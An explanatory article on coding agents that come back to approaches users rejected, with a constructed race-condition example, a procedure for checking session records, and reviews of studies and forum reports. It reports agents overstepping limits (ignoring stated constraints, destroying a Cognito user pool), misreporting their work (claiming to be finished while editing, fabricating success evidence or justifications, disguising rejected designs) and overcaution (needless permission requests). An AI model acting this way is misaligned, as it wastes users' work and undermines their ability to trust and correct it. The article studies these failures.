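# Coding agents that return to approaches the user has rejected

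## What a rejected approach is and how an agent comes back to it

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. Developers give agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex a task in ordinary language, review the work, and step in when they dislike the direction. Sometimes they object to the agent's *approach*, whatever the outcome. An approach is a way of solving the problem, and many different pieces of code can carry out the same one. A *rejection* is a statement in which the user explicitly tells the agent not to use an approach, with or without giving a reason. A *return* is a new attempt at the rejected approach after the agent has tried at least one alternative, made without the user having allowed the approach again.

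### How a rejection reaches the agent

A program called the *harness* supplies the model's tools, assembles the text the model sees and decides when a run ends. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message to the user. One turn, from the user's message to the agent's closing message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

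*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides from August 2026, separates three layers: the model picks the next step, the harness checks the request against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs the process. The model never touches a file directly. Output from the process, such as "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", becomes part of the model's next input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

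An agent's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results in one run. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a list of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, where t is the reasoning the model expresses, a the action and r the result. They studied 120 runs on known bugs with no user present, so their triples have no element for a user's objections.

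When a user objects during a session, the objection goes into the *context*, the text the model can see when it chooses its next step. Anthropic says Claude Code's context includes the conversation so far, file contents, command outputs, the project's instruction files and the system's own instructions. In Bolin's example, a user tells Codex that a diagram lacks a bike shed, and the harness adds one item to the end of a list, with type "message", role "user" and the user's sentence as its text. Codex's four roles are, from highest priority to lowest, system, developer, user and assistant, so the user's words outrank the model's own earlier messages. But the objection is still one piece of text among many, and adding it does not disable a tool or block an edit.

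In Claude Code, a user can type a correction while the agent is working, and the model receives it as soon as the current tool calls finish, before the next step. The correction may not last through a long session, though. Each result adds to the list of messages the model reads, and when the list nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this.

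### A constructed session: the intermittent test

The following session is invented. A web shop has a test that places an order and then loads the invoice from the database. Placing the order starts a background worker that writes the invoice. About one run in twenty fails because the invoice is not there yet. This is a race, meaning that the outcome depends on whether the write or the read finishes first. The user asks a coding agent to fix the test.

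The agent reads the files, reproduces the failure, and at step 4 inserts a five-second pause before the read. The test passes. At step 5 the user writes, "do not fix this by waiting longer, find the race".

At step 9 the agent adds a lock around the database access so that the read and the write cannot overlap. The test still fails now and then, because a lock stops two operations from running at once but does not control which runs first. At step 14 the agent gives the test its own data, in case other tests were deleting the invoice, but the test still fails. At step 19 the agent writes a helper function that checks for the invoice every tenth of a second and gives up after five seconds. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has made the test robust.

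```python
# step 4
time.sleep(5)
assert load_invoice(order_id) is not None

# step 19
def load_when_ready(order_id, limit=5.0):
    deadline = time.monotonic() + limit
    while time.monotonic() < deadline:
        invoice = load_invoice(order_id)
        if invoice is not None:
            return invoice
        time.sleep(0.1)
    return None

assert load_when_ready(order_id) is not None
```

The second version takes the same approach as the first, although it shares hardly any lines with it and has a new function, a loop and a different assertion. Both versions delay the read in the hope that the write will have finished by then, and both fail if the worker needs six seconds. Neither changes the order of the two operations, which is where the user told the agent to look. The other conditions of a return also hold: the user spoke at step 5, the agent then tried two alternatives, and nobody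 withdrew the rejection in between. If the agent had responded to step 5 by raising the pause to ten seconds, it would have disobeyed just as plainly, but that would be an ordinary broken instruction because the agent would have tried no alternative in between.

The helper in step 19 is still a way of waiting longer, even though it checks repeatedly instead of pausing for a fixed time. An engineer might argue that it is better than a fixed pause because it usually finishes within a fraction of a second, and that many teams test background work this way. This may be true, and the agent should make that argument to the user.

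Researchers who judge trajectories also compare them by approach. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), a model grades whether a coding agent stayed committed to a stalled approach, and its instructions are to weigh "semantic intent and trajectory effects rather than surface differences". The study concerns *loops*, which are repeated actions or approaches that bring no progress, whether or not a user rejected them. The same rule applies to rejected approaches. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) faced the opposite risk in *SWE-WhatIf* when they built simulated users from recorded sessions. Their system records what each user required, and a review step looks for requirements so narrow that they would penalise a functionally equivalent solution, such as a requirement to use a particular function name.

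An agent can also read a rejection too broadly. Suppose the agent had found that the worker sends a signal when the invoice is in the database, and had made the test wait for that signal. The word "wait" would appear in the code and the test would pause, but the read would always come after the write, however slow the worker was. The user would probably accept that as having found the race.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a real session that comes close to a return. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent edited the configuration of the project's Cognito user pool, Amazon's store for user accounts. The edit recreated the pool and destroyed existing user data. The developer condemned the change in strong language. Soon afterwards the agent's edits were about to delete the pool again, and the agent acknowledged this, writing that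 it had just tried to modify the pool "AGAIN". Tang and colleagues classify the episode as a violation of developer constraints, which is what their study counts. The agent certainly repeated a condemned change, but it may not have returned to it in the strict sense, because the quoted turns do not show whether it tried anything else in between.

### Four cases that look alike

In a long trajectory several kinds of repetition look much the same, and only one of them is a return.

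| What the agent does | In the session of the intermittent test | What stood against it | May the agent go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries the same command | Runs the test again after step 9 without changing anything | At most, an identical result a moment earlier | Yes, though it may be wasting time |
| Retries an approach that only a test ruled out | Brings back the lock at step 23, having found a second place that writes invoices | The failure at step 9 | Yes |
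| Returns to an approach the user ruled out | Writes the retry helper at step 19 | The user's words at step 5 | Not without asking |
| Uses an approach the user has reopened | Writes the same helper after the user says at step 17, "all right, let it wait for the invoice" | Nothing any more | Yes, within what the user allowed |

Retrying the same command is the easiest behavior to define. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetitive action when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, and reports this in 12.4% of one model's samples. Bouzenia and Pradel use "repetition" for the same action performed twice in a row without new effect. In one run in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent failed eight times to run a single test, mostly because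 it kept using a command that could not find the module. The study also describes agents re-running tests that had already given a clear answer, with no change to the code in between. All three works describe loops, and none counts returns to a rejected approach. Repeating an identical command can also be good practice when a test fails intermittently, because running it fifty times helps show whether it still fails.

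An agent may return to an approach that only a test ruled out. The failure at step 9 showed that the lock didn't work in the code as it was then. If the agent later learns that invoices come from two places and that it had locked only one, the old failure is little evidence against a lock that covers both. A rule that forbade every approach that had ever failed would stop the agent from going back to a good idea after removing what broke it, as a competent engineer would.

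*Reopening* is the user's decision that the agent may use a rejected approach after all. An edit that uses the approach then counts as ordinary work rather than a return. The user models of Kim and colleagues include conditions under which a person drops a request, for instance when a new fact leads them to give up one approach for another. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions, labels users "mind changers" if they shift the goal during a session or reverse earlier instructions. The label fits 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 8.0% of the others. Because it covers any change of goal, these figures don't measure how often users reopen rejected approaches, but they do show that an agent should not treat a user's earlier instructions as permanent.

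The agent should therefore follow the user's latest decision, and it can also go wrong by holding to an earlier one that has been reversed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) records an agent that quoted an architectural verdict from an old log entry although a newer entry had reversed it. In the constructed session, the same mistake would be to refuse the retry helper after step 17 because of what the user said at step 5. Only the user can reopen a rejected approach. If the agent writes at step 18 that "waiting now appears to be the only workable option", that is the agent's opinion, and the user's silence is not permission.

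### Why a passing test does not cancel a rejection

A user's rejection differs from a failed test, although both reach the model as text and seem to mean that something did not work. A test result records what the code did at one moment, and the agent can check it by running the test again. A rejection is a decision, and the agent may have no way to see the reasons for it.

The user gave no reason for rejecting the pause at step 5. Perhaps the company pays for its test servers by the minute, in which case the retry helper removes most of the objection because it rarely takes the full five seconds. Or perhaps customers have been complaining about missing invoices because the shop's checkout page reads the database just as early as the test does. The helper would then be as bad as the pause, and arguably worse than no fix, since the one test that revealed a real fault would now pass with the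 fault still there. The reason could also be team policy or the work of maintaining another helper. The test output doesn't show which reason applies. The passing result at step 19 shows only that the test can pass if it waits, which was already known at step 4.

Baumann and colleagues make this distinction in their labels for user pushback. They label a message a *failure report* when something is broken and a *rejection* when the output is unwanted "even if functional". Their categories don't exactly match the terms used above, because they reserve "rejection" for a plain refusal such as "undo that". They file "forget that approach, try Y" under *correction*, since it supplies a new direction. The user's sentence at step 5, which forbids one thing and asks for another, would also count as a correction, so anyone looking for rejected approaches in their dataset has to search both categories.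 The labels are also imperfect, since the model that assigned them agreed with human annotators on 67 of 100 test prompts.

People may reject code even when it passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that uses tests to score solutions. Project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to feedback, and METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents' age matters less here than the gap between what the tests accepted and what the maintainers would accept.

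Part of that gap comes from knowledge that is not in the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) cites an analysis by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 rejected changes proposed by Claude Code. Most were rejected because of project context, such as an alternative solution or the size of the change, rather than flaws in the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines the comments agents make on proposed code changes, which developers then decide whether to act on. In 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved, the two most common explanations were that the agent's suggestion was wrong and that the developers had made the design choice on purpose. Neither study covers agents returning to rejected approaches, but together they make it likely that a user who says "not like this" often knows something that the repository does not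 contain. The lecture slides from UT Austin advise users to state "constraints the repository cannot reveal" in their first request.

Tests cannot detect violations of some constraints. One requirement in Kim and colleagues' work is that a fix must not skip the failing test. An agent that violates this requirement still gets a clean test run, because a skipped test cannot fail.

The user's rejection may still be mistaken, and by step 14 the agent has learned that a lock and separate test data do not help, which the user did not know at step 5. With those two options gone, the model may again rank waiting highest, while the user's objection is fourteen steps back in the context unless a *rejection record*, a stored list of rejected approaches, brings it forward again. The failures give the agent a good reason to tell the user what happened and ask whether a bounded wait would now be acceptable.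 If the user agrees, the agent can add the code from step 19 unchanged.

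## Confirming a return from the session record

A reader can confirm a return only if the record shows both what the user ruled out and what the agent later put into the code. A chat log without the edits or a version history without the user's messages is not enough. Most records show each edit as a *diff*, a list of the lines it removed and added.

### The procedure

1. Find the rejection and copy it out word for word, with its place in the record. Users don't always type it into the chat. They may write it as a comment on a diff or as a note when they refuse a tool call, so the search has to cover those too.
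2. Write down the approach the user rejected, the reason if there was one, and the scope, meaning the parts of the code and the circumstances in which the rejection holds. Mark whatever is a guess.
3. List the agent's later attempts at the same problem in order, each with its diff and its outcome.
4. Compare each attempt with the rejected approach by what the code does. Function names, comments and commit messages count neither for nor against a match.
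5. For every match, read all the user's messages between the rejection and that attempt, and look for a reopening.
6. Count the alternatives the agent tried in between. An alternative has to appear as an edit or a command. An idea that the agent merely mentioned doesn't count, nor does a reworded version of the rejected approach. If there are none, record a broken instruction.

A rule from Kim and colleagues' user study helps with the first step. They had a language model judge whether a person's latest message pushed back on the agent's work, based on what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, not on tone alone. The model also had to state in one sentence which words decided its judgment and which part of the agent's turn they were aimed at. A reader who can't write that sentence has probably not found a rejection. However, pushback is broader than rejection, because it also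 includes interruptions and questions that merely doubt a choice the agent made.

A user who changes a request has not necessarily rejected anything. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward signals for coding agents, gives an example in its labelling instructions. A user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. Because the agent did what the user wanted at the time, labellers are told to treat the message as the user's self-correction. Another example is relevant to step 5. The agent finishes testing one scenario, and the user writes "Okay" and asks for the next. Labellers are told not to read this as approval of the finished work. By the same reasoning, a user who moves on to another task has not reopened a rejected approach.

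### How broad a rejection is

If the user gave a reason for the rejection, it usually shows how broadly the rejection applies. A variant with the fault the user complained about is the same approach, however different it looks, but it is debatable whether one that removes the fault is too. If the user gave no reason, the reader has to compare how the approaches work, which is why the retry helper in the intermittent test session counts as the same approach as the fixed pause.

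A loose description of the mechanism can match almost anything. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes two bugs that Claude introduced days apart, one in a Go backend and one in a React frontend, and calls them the same failure because in both cases the code looked correct and wasn't. That may be a fair complaint about the model, but it would be useless as a matching rule because most bugs are in code that looked correct to whoever wrote it.

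Some users make an objection obvious without stating it. In *Agent keeps applying removed code*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes deleting part of a suggested change, asking for something further, and finding the deleted code back in the file. The user clearly didn't want those lines at that moment, but the deletion doesn't show whether they objected to the approach or to some detail, and the agent may not have known that the user made the deletion. Baumann and colleagues describe an interruption that is just as hard to interpret. A user had asked for a change to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the original request word for word, without mentioning whether the agent could install anything later.

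When a message has two possible readings, the reader should write down both and apply both in the remaining steps. Often the later attempt matches the rejected approach under either reading, so the ambiguity makes no difference. If it matches only under the broader reading, the verdict should be "unclear", and the next step is to ask the user. The user's answer determines what the agent may do from then on, but it doesn't make the earlier attempt disobedient, because the agent didn't have that answer when it chose the edit.

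### A written matching rule

Two careful readers can agree on the wording of a rejection and still disagree about whether an edit goes against it. In *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes building a product in which a language model was supposed to write the replies. The user had told Codex not to add canned replies, including response templates, answers triggered by keywords and fixed text imposed after the model had answered. According to the user, Codex agreed but later built the same thing under names such as "fallback handling" and "guard blocks". The thread contains no diffs, so the two edits below are invented.

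```python
# edit A, described as a "timeout notice"
except ModelTimeout:
    return Reply("The assistant is unavailable. Please try again.")

# edit B, described as "fallback handling"
if confidence < 0.4:
    return Reply(FALLBACK_TEXT[topic])
```

Edit B picks a prepared answer by topic, which makes it a response template, so both readers would match it to the rejection. They might well disagree about edit A. One would say that the customer receives fixed text that no model wrote, which the user had forbidden. The other would reply that the user objected to canned text replacing an answer, and that during an outage there is no answer to replace.

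They can settle this by writing down what counts as a match, preferably before they look at the later edits:

> An edit matches if it can send a customer a reply that the model did not write for that conversation, whatever the edit is called and wherever it appears. A notice that the service has failed does not count as such a reply.

Under this rule, edit B matches and edit A doesn't. If the readers find a case that the rule doesn't cover, they add a line to the rule and recheck the attempts they have already judged. They can catch most bad rules by checking that the rule matches the attempt the user originally rejected and doesn't match what the user asked for instead.

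A written rule makes the readers consistent, but their exception for outages may still be wrong, and only the user can confirm it. The Codex user eventually planned a similar rule that required replies to customers to come from the model, apart from narrow exceptions on an approved list. Under that rule, Edit A would be acceptable only if it was on the list.

### Why the diff counts and the reply does not

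An agent's reply can be wrong about what the agent did. In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes telling Claude to reread a file. Claude reported that it had, but a setting in its tool call limited how much it read, so it loaded 30 lines and skipped about four-fifths of the text. On a later attempt it loaded 15 lines. The user could discover the omissions only from the tool calls.

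Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, measured a related mismatch, in which an agent claims that the code needs no more work but edits it in the same turn. They gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java programs already in good shape: 50 reference solutions to algorithm problems and ten highly graded student projects. A simulated developer then asked ten times in a row for more refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), but was not allowed to specify what to change, where, how or why. Across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Most of the improvement in measured code quality came in the first turn.

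The figures below are for the algorithm programs.

| Model | Average turn of the first stop | Lines changed up to the first stop, as a multiple of the original program | Turns with a stop claim that still contained edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.24 | 9.41 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.22 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to 10 | 9.52 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | close to 10 | 20.52 | 4.0% |
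| GPT-5.4 | close to 10 | 30.97 | 16.0% |

On the student projects, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it reported that it was finished, more than twice the rate of any other model. It also stopped earliest on the algorithm programs and changed the most code after stopping, 6.69 times the size of the original. The low percentages for the GPT models don't show that they tend to leave finished code alone, since they seldom stopped at all.

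The percentages in the last column depend on a list of phrases. Jiang and colleagues searched each turn's reasoning and reply for wording such as "The code is already well-refactored", and tuned the list against the turns without edits. They report a precision of 0.72, and the list caught 430 of the 454 turns without edits, so it also flagged about 167 turns in which the agent did edit. Those 167 turns count as detector errors in the precision score but as agents contradicting themselves in the table. Some are surely real contradictions, but one group of phrases covers requests for a concrete goal, so the list could also flag an agent that edited the code, described the edit honestly and then asked what the user would like next. Jiang and colleagues hand-labelled the turns without edits but report no similar reading of the 167. An earlier version of the list flagged 836 turns with edits,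 so the rate depends heavily on the choice of phrases.

The study also does not count returns to rejected approaches. The simulated developer kept asking for edits and rejected nothing, so an agent that edited after claiming to be done was following instructions. The study therefore did not measure loops without a user or violations of a user's instructions. The simulated developer was also a deliberate worst case, although the agents kept editing when the requests sounded more expert and when the projects were much larger.

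Another of the study's measures comes closer to capturing such a return. It counts classes and methods that an agent deleted and later restored, which happened 1.32 times per algorithm program with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 times with either Claude model. But the agent deleted this code without any objection from a user. The measure also tracks only whole methods or classes, so it would miss a single line that adds a pause. For someone checking a session, the practical lesson is just that an agent can write "no further changes are needed" in a turn whose diff is not empty.

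### The agent's own explanation

People naturally ask the agent why it went back to an approach they had ruled out. The model composes its answer afterwards from the text in its context, and it has no log of how it chose the edit. The answer may be right, but a wrong answer can sound just as plausible.

A terminal record posted by wtfrank in *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored* shows the problem. The user was working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in agy, a console client discussed on Google's AI developer forum. The agent proposed a new README file. The user sent a correction to line 192, and the client offered the same text again. When the user declined the file and complained, the agent replied that the feedback had been in a part of the conversation that was truncated. This explanation is doubtful because the user had sent the comment only a moment earlier, so the client may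 never have passed it to the model. Either way, the comment would have been missing from the model's context, so the model had no basis for saying which had happened. This was also not a return, because the agent had tried nothing else between the two proposals.

An agent's explanations can also contradict each other. In *AI Assistant Ignores User Instructions and Makes Unauthorized Changes*, a user asked Cursor's agent how it could just ignore and forget the rules. The agent said it had no good explanation, then blamed a flaw in its programming, suggested that the rules might not be reaching its context, and said it was actively ignoring what it knew it should do. It had also just written that it could see the rules in the file. Tech Trenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* mentions a bug report in which Claude committed code without permission and later confessed that it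 had "fabricated a justification". If the confession was true, the original explanation was false, but there is no more evidence for the confession than for the explanation.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the session. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed complaints about Claude Code to several changes it had made to the product, including one to the default reasoning effort. Its engineers had been investigating since early March, and at first neither internal use nor their tests reproduced the problems. A model questioned about one bad edit had no access to this information.

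An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If an agent claims it never saw the rejection, someone with access to the harness's logs can check what text the model received. Agents are more useful when the question is about files. The Codex user with the canned replies asked the agent to inspect the repository. It reported that the rule was already written in several places, which the user could verify by opening the files.

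### What users have reported

Users of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor have posted many complaints about repetition, but none of the reports discussed here documents the rejection, the failed alternatives and the return together.

The thread about canned replies comes nearest to confirming a return. The user states the rejection precisely, claims to have repeated the project's constraints more than 20 times, and describes the forbidden design coming back under new names. But the user provides no transcript and doesn't mention what Codex tried in between. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, another user describes asking for a benchmark with the same settings as an existing one. Codex added one or two of the settings and left stubs marked "planned" for the rest. The user clearly rejected this approach, telling Codex that committing stubs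 was unacceptable, and complains of having to repeat instructions five times. This account is also a recollection, and it doesn't mention what Codex tried in between either.

Most of the other threads are about loops. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, treats infinite loops and failure to follow instructions as separate categories. One sign of a loop in the study is that the agent makes the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. An agent that returns to a rejected approach after trying two real alternatives might never show that sign.

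In *Endless loop correcting, never seeking user input*, a Cursor agent made six wrong attempts to repair a user's Windows batch file. The user posted the file but not the conversation. A Cursor representative tried the same file and got a working fix at once, so the failure doesn't happen every time. The user had not ruled out any approach and was angry that the agent never asked before continuing. In *How to stop Codex from rushing fixes?*, a user similarly complained that Codex applied a second fix without giving them a chance to reject it. Codex was about to attempt another when the user aborted the run.

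In other loops, the agent never changes its approach. In *Looping behaviour*, Claude Opus 4.6 kept restarting the same planning document, which Cursor's staff called a known issue with long contexts and large files. In *Incident Report*, a Gemini CLI user describes how the agent acknowledged a malformed tool call, planned a correction and then sent the same malformed call again. The user in *Claude Opus 4 loops endlessly & ignores code‑fix instructions* reports getting identical text in reply after reply.

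Reports on Claude Code's issue tracker have drawn more attention, but the ones that the press and bloggers describe are about other failures. Tech Trenches cites one whose author estimates that half of all token use goes on asking Claude again to follow its instructions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, AMD's AI director Stella Laurenzo based a complaint on more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. TechRadar quotes the complaint's count of cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission, which rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

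The failed alternatives are probably missing because a user annoyed about a return has little reason to list what the agent tried first. The full record often exists but isn't public. Cursor's staff ask for a request ID so that they can look up the session. In *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, they looked it up, found that the system had processed every request correctly, and attributed the repetition to the length of the conversation, which had reached 33 messages. Other forum readers have only the user's description and the staff's reply.

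## How often agents loop and what it costs

Forum complaints show that users run into repetition, but not how often. Some researchers have collected real sessions and counted users' objections to the agent's work, often made because it had broken an instruction. Others have examined benchmark runs, in which an agent works on a set task, and some of them measured loops. Neither kind of study counts returns to rejected approaches, because benchmark runs have no user to reject anything and the session studies don't track what the agent tried between an objection and a later mistake.

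### Broken instructions in real sessions

Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in a code editor and the rest in a terminal. They counted episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns visible in the log because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every episode it found, with quotations. This produced 29,896 records, many of them unfounded. The model had sometimes criticised conduct that the developer never complained about, or claimed that the agent had skipped work which the log would not have shown anyway. In a second pass, the model checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. Two human experts read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. Human raters scored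 the method's coverage of 30 complete sessions at an average of 1.77 out of 2, so it probably finds most of the episodes visible in a log.

The most common problem label, applied to 38.33% of episodes, was for agents violating a constraint the developer had stated. That is about 6,200 episodes, or three for every ten sessions. The share was 49.49% in terminal sessions and 32.26% in editors. The label covers much more than returning to rejected approaches. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, ignored a to-do list they were supposed to reuse, and turned a small database change into a full migration.

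A return would normally receive this label too, so the returns in the study are an unknown share of those 6,200 episodes. The actual number of returns could exceed 6,200, because the study includes an episode only if the developer objects. If the user in the intermittent test session had overlooked the retry helper, or had quietly rewritten the test by hand, the study would not have included that return.

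The method also makes it hard to pick out returns to rejected approaches among the 6,200. Tang and colleagues shortened long agent turns to their beginning and end, keeping between 500 and 5,000 characters depending on the length of the session. In the intermittent test session, the agent's work from step 6 to step 19 is a single turn, so the cut could remove the lock and the separate test data, which show that the agent had tried alternatives. When the researchers reran 30 sessions with the full turns, the episodes they found overlapped with the original set by 81.8%. They conclude that the cuts rarely matter. That conclusion is reasonable for finding episodes, but the overlap doesn't show that the details within an episode survive.

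The appendix includes one episode for each of the study's seven kinds of problem. Only the Cognito episode described earlier resembles a return to a rejected approach. In the other six, the developer had not ruled anything out before the agent went wrong. For example, one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the presentation instead of answering.

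The Cognito episode is also unusually severe, as one of 11 in which the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only effort and trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to undo.

### Causes, resolutions and repeat offences

GPT-5.4 also assigned causes, attributing 4.30% of all episodes to context loss. Under the labelling instructions, this term covers any output that conflicts with something clearly established earlier, whether or not the agent had lost that information, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents forget. In one of the study's examples, an agent went back to an earlier style of user interface, which could well be a return to a rejected approach if the developer had rejected that style.

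The 4.30% could also be far too low. The largest category, at 36.49%, is a catch-all for agents that failed to follow a clear instruction when the log showed no more specific reason. The model could not determine a cause for another 26.85%. Some of these agents may have lost the instruction from their context without any sign of this in the conversation. People also found causes hard to judge. The two experts agreed with each other on 65% of a sample of 100 records, and the model matched their final labels on 72%.

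Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a visible resolution. The outcome of the rest is unknown, largely because developers report failures more often than they confirm that something now works. Among the 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure doesn't measure how often agents notice their own mistakes, because the study looks for episodes in which a developer pushed back and so leaves out most of the mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained.

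Problems also tended to persist from one session to the next in the same repository. After a session with at least one episode of misalignment, the probability that the next session also had one was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. These figures include every kind of misalignment, so a faulty test in one session and an ignored instruction in the next would count as persistence. Each kind of problem was more likely than chance to be followed by the same kind, but two constraint violations in a row may involve different constraints. The gap could also appear even if nothing carried over between sessions, because some repositories have longer sessions, harder work or more demanding developers, and would therefore have more episodes in every session.

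Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share of episodes that were constraint violations rose. Agents may have improved at writing code faster than at following instructions. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the larger share does not show that agents broke instructions more often.

### How often users push back

The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* measures friction more broadly. Baumann and colleagues found that users in its Claude Code sessions pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, for a combined 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from the dataset's first release, in April, so the two studies' results are not independent.

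Pushback includes changes of mind as well as failure reports. When a user writes "on second thought, skip the tests", the agent may have done exactly what the user first asked, so a pushback rate of about half does not mean that users reject half of what agents do. The model that separated pushback from ordinary prompts matched the human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts. The pushback rate also depends on the work, and it reached 74% for prompts about an application's visible interface, where users often want to adjust details they can only judge once they see them. Even an exact count of rejections would only measure how often agents have a rejected approach to return to.

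Baumann and colleagues also had a second model score each session's success from 0 to 100. Its instructions list two signs that an agent is getting nowhere, which come closer to describing a return: the user repeats the same correction, or the agent retries a failed approach without changing strategy. In one session that scored 10, the agent kept modifying the wrong animation setting although the user corrected it. But the score also reflects code quality, how the session ended and other factors, so a session with a return can still score well if the agent eventually finishes the job.

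In the same study, only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users deleted about 30% before committing. Some of the deleted code must have come from approaches that users had ruled out, but the line counts don't show how much, and people delete code for many other reasons. The worst sessions may also be missing from the dataset, because a session is not recorded if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. Users seem especially likely to do this when an agent repeatedly returns to an approach they rejected.

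### Loops in failed benchmark runs

The best figures on the cost of loops come from runs without a user. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that scores only the final state of the system. They ran seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on 89 tasks. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation of each failed run, then two people read the whole run and settled the labels.

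For every failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome and the later step after which they saw no successful recovery. They called all the steps after that wasted. In half of the runs, the agent had made the deciding error by step 7 and the run had become unrecoverable by about step 12, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. They then recorded what the agent mainly did with its remaining steps.

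| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents repeated themselves or repaired the wrong problem in 39% of the failed runs, and these runs accounted for 68% of the wasted steps. Repairing the wrong problem was the more wasteful of the two. The agent may look productive because each repair differs from the last, and a check for repeated commands would probably miss the problem.

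The 15% covers only runs in which repetition was the main activity after the run had become unrecoverable. Zhao and colleagues did not count shorter loops, loops earlier in a run or loops in successful runs, so more than 15% of the runs may have contained a loop. The 21 combinations of model and harness solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Current models fail less often on many benchmarks, so the study's percentages may now be higher or lower.

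A benchmark like this would count the constructed example of a return as a success, because the retry helper passes the test. No annotator would then check the run for wasted steps.

Zhao and colleagues also compared how long agents spent trying to recover from a deciding error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. The researchers recommend limiting repair attempts, since a recovery that drags on is rarely worth continuing. A limit is sensible, but the two medians aren't enough to set it. Half of the successful recoveries took at least 5 steps, and some may have taken more than 12, so anyone choosing a limit needs to know how many successful recoveries it would cut off. Failed attempts also tend to be longer simply because they don't end early in success.

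Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. A successful run never becomes unrecoverable, so its agent had the entire run to respond, while the agent in a failed run often had only a few steps.

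The annotators knew how each run ended, so a better harness would not necessarily have avoided all the wasted steps. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model only the beginning of a run, it flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

### Does looping cause failure?

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) expected failed runs to be longer than successful ones because agents get stuck and pursue approaches that don't work. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, their comparison of three agents on SWE-bench, found that failed runs were longer. Neither this study nor Bouzenia and Pradel's earlier one could separate the effect of being stuck from that of task difficulty.

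An agent's failed runs can be longer than its successful ones even if it never loops, because it may fail more often on tasks that take more steps. Suppose an easy task takes 20 steps and a hard one 60, whether or not the agent succeeds, and the agent solves nine of ten easy tasks and one of five hard ones. Its ten successes average (9 × 20 + 60) / 10 = 24 steps, and its five failures average (20 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 52, more than twice as many.

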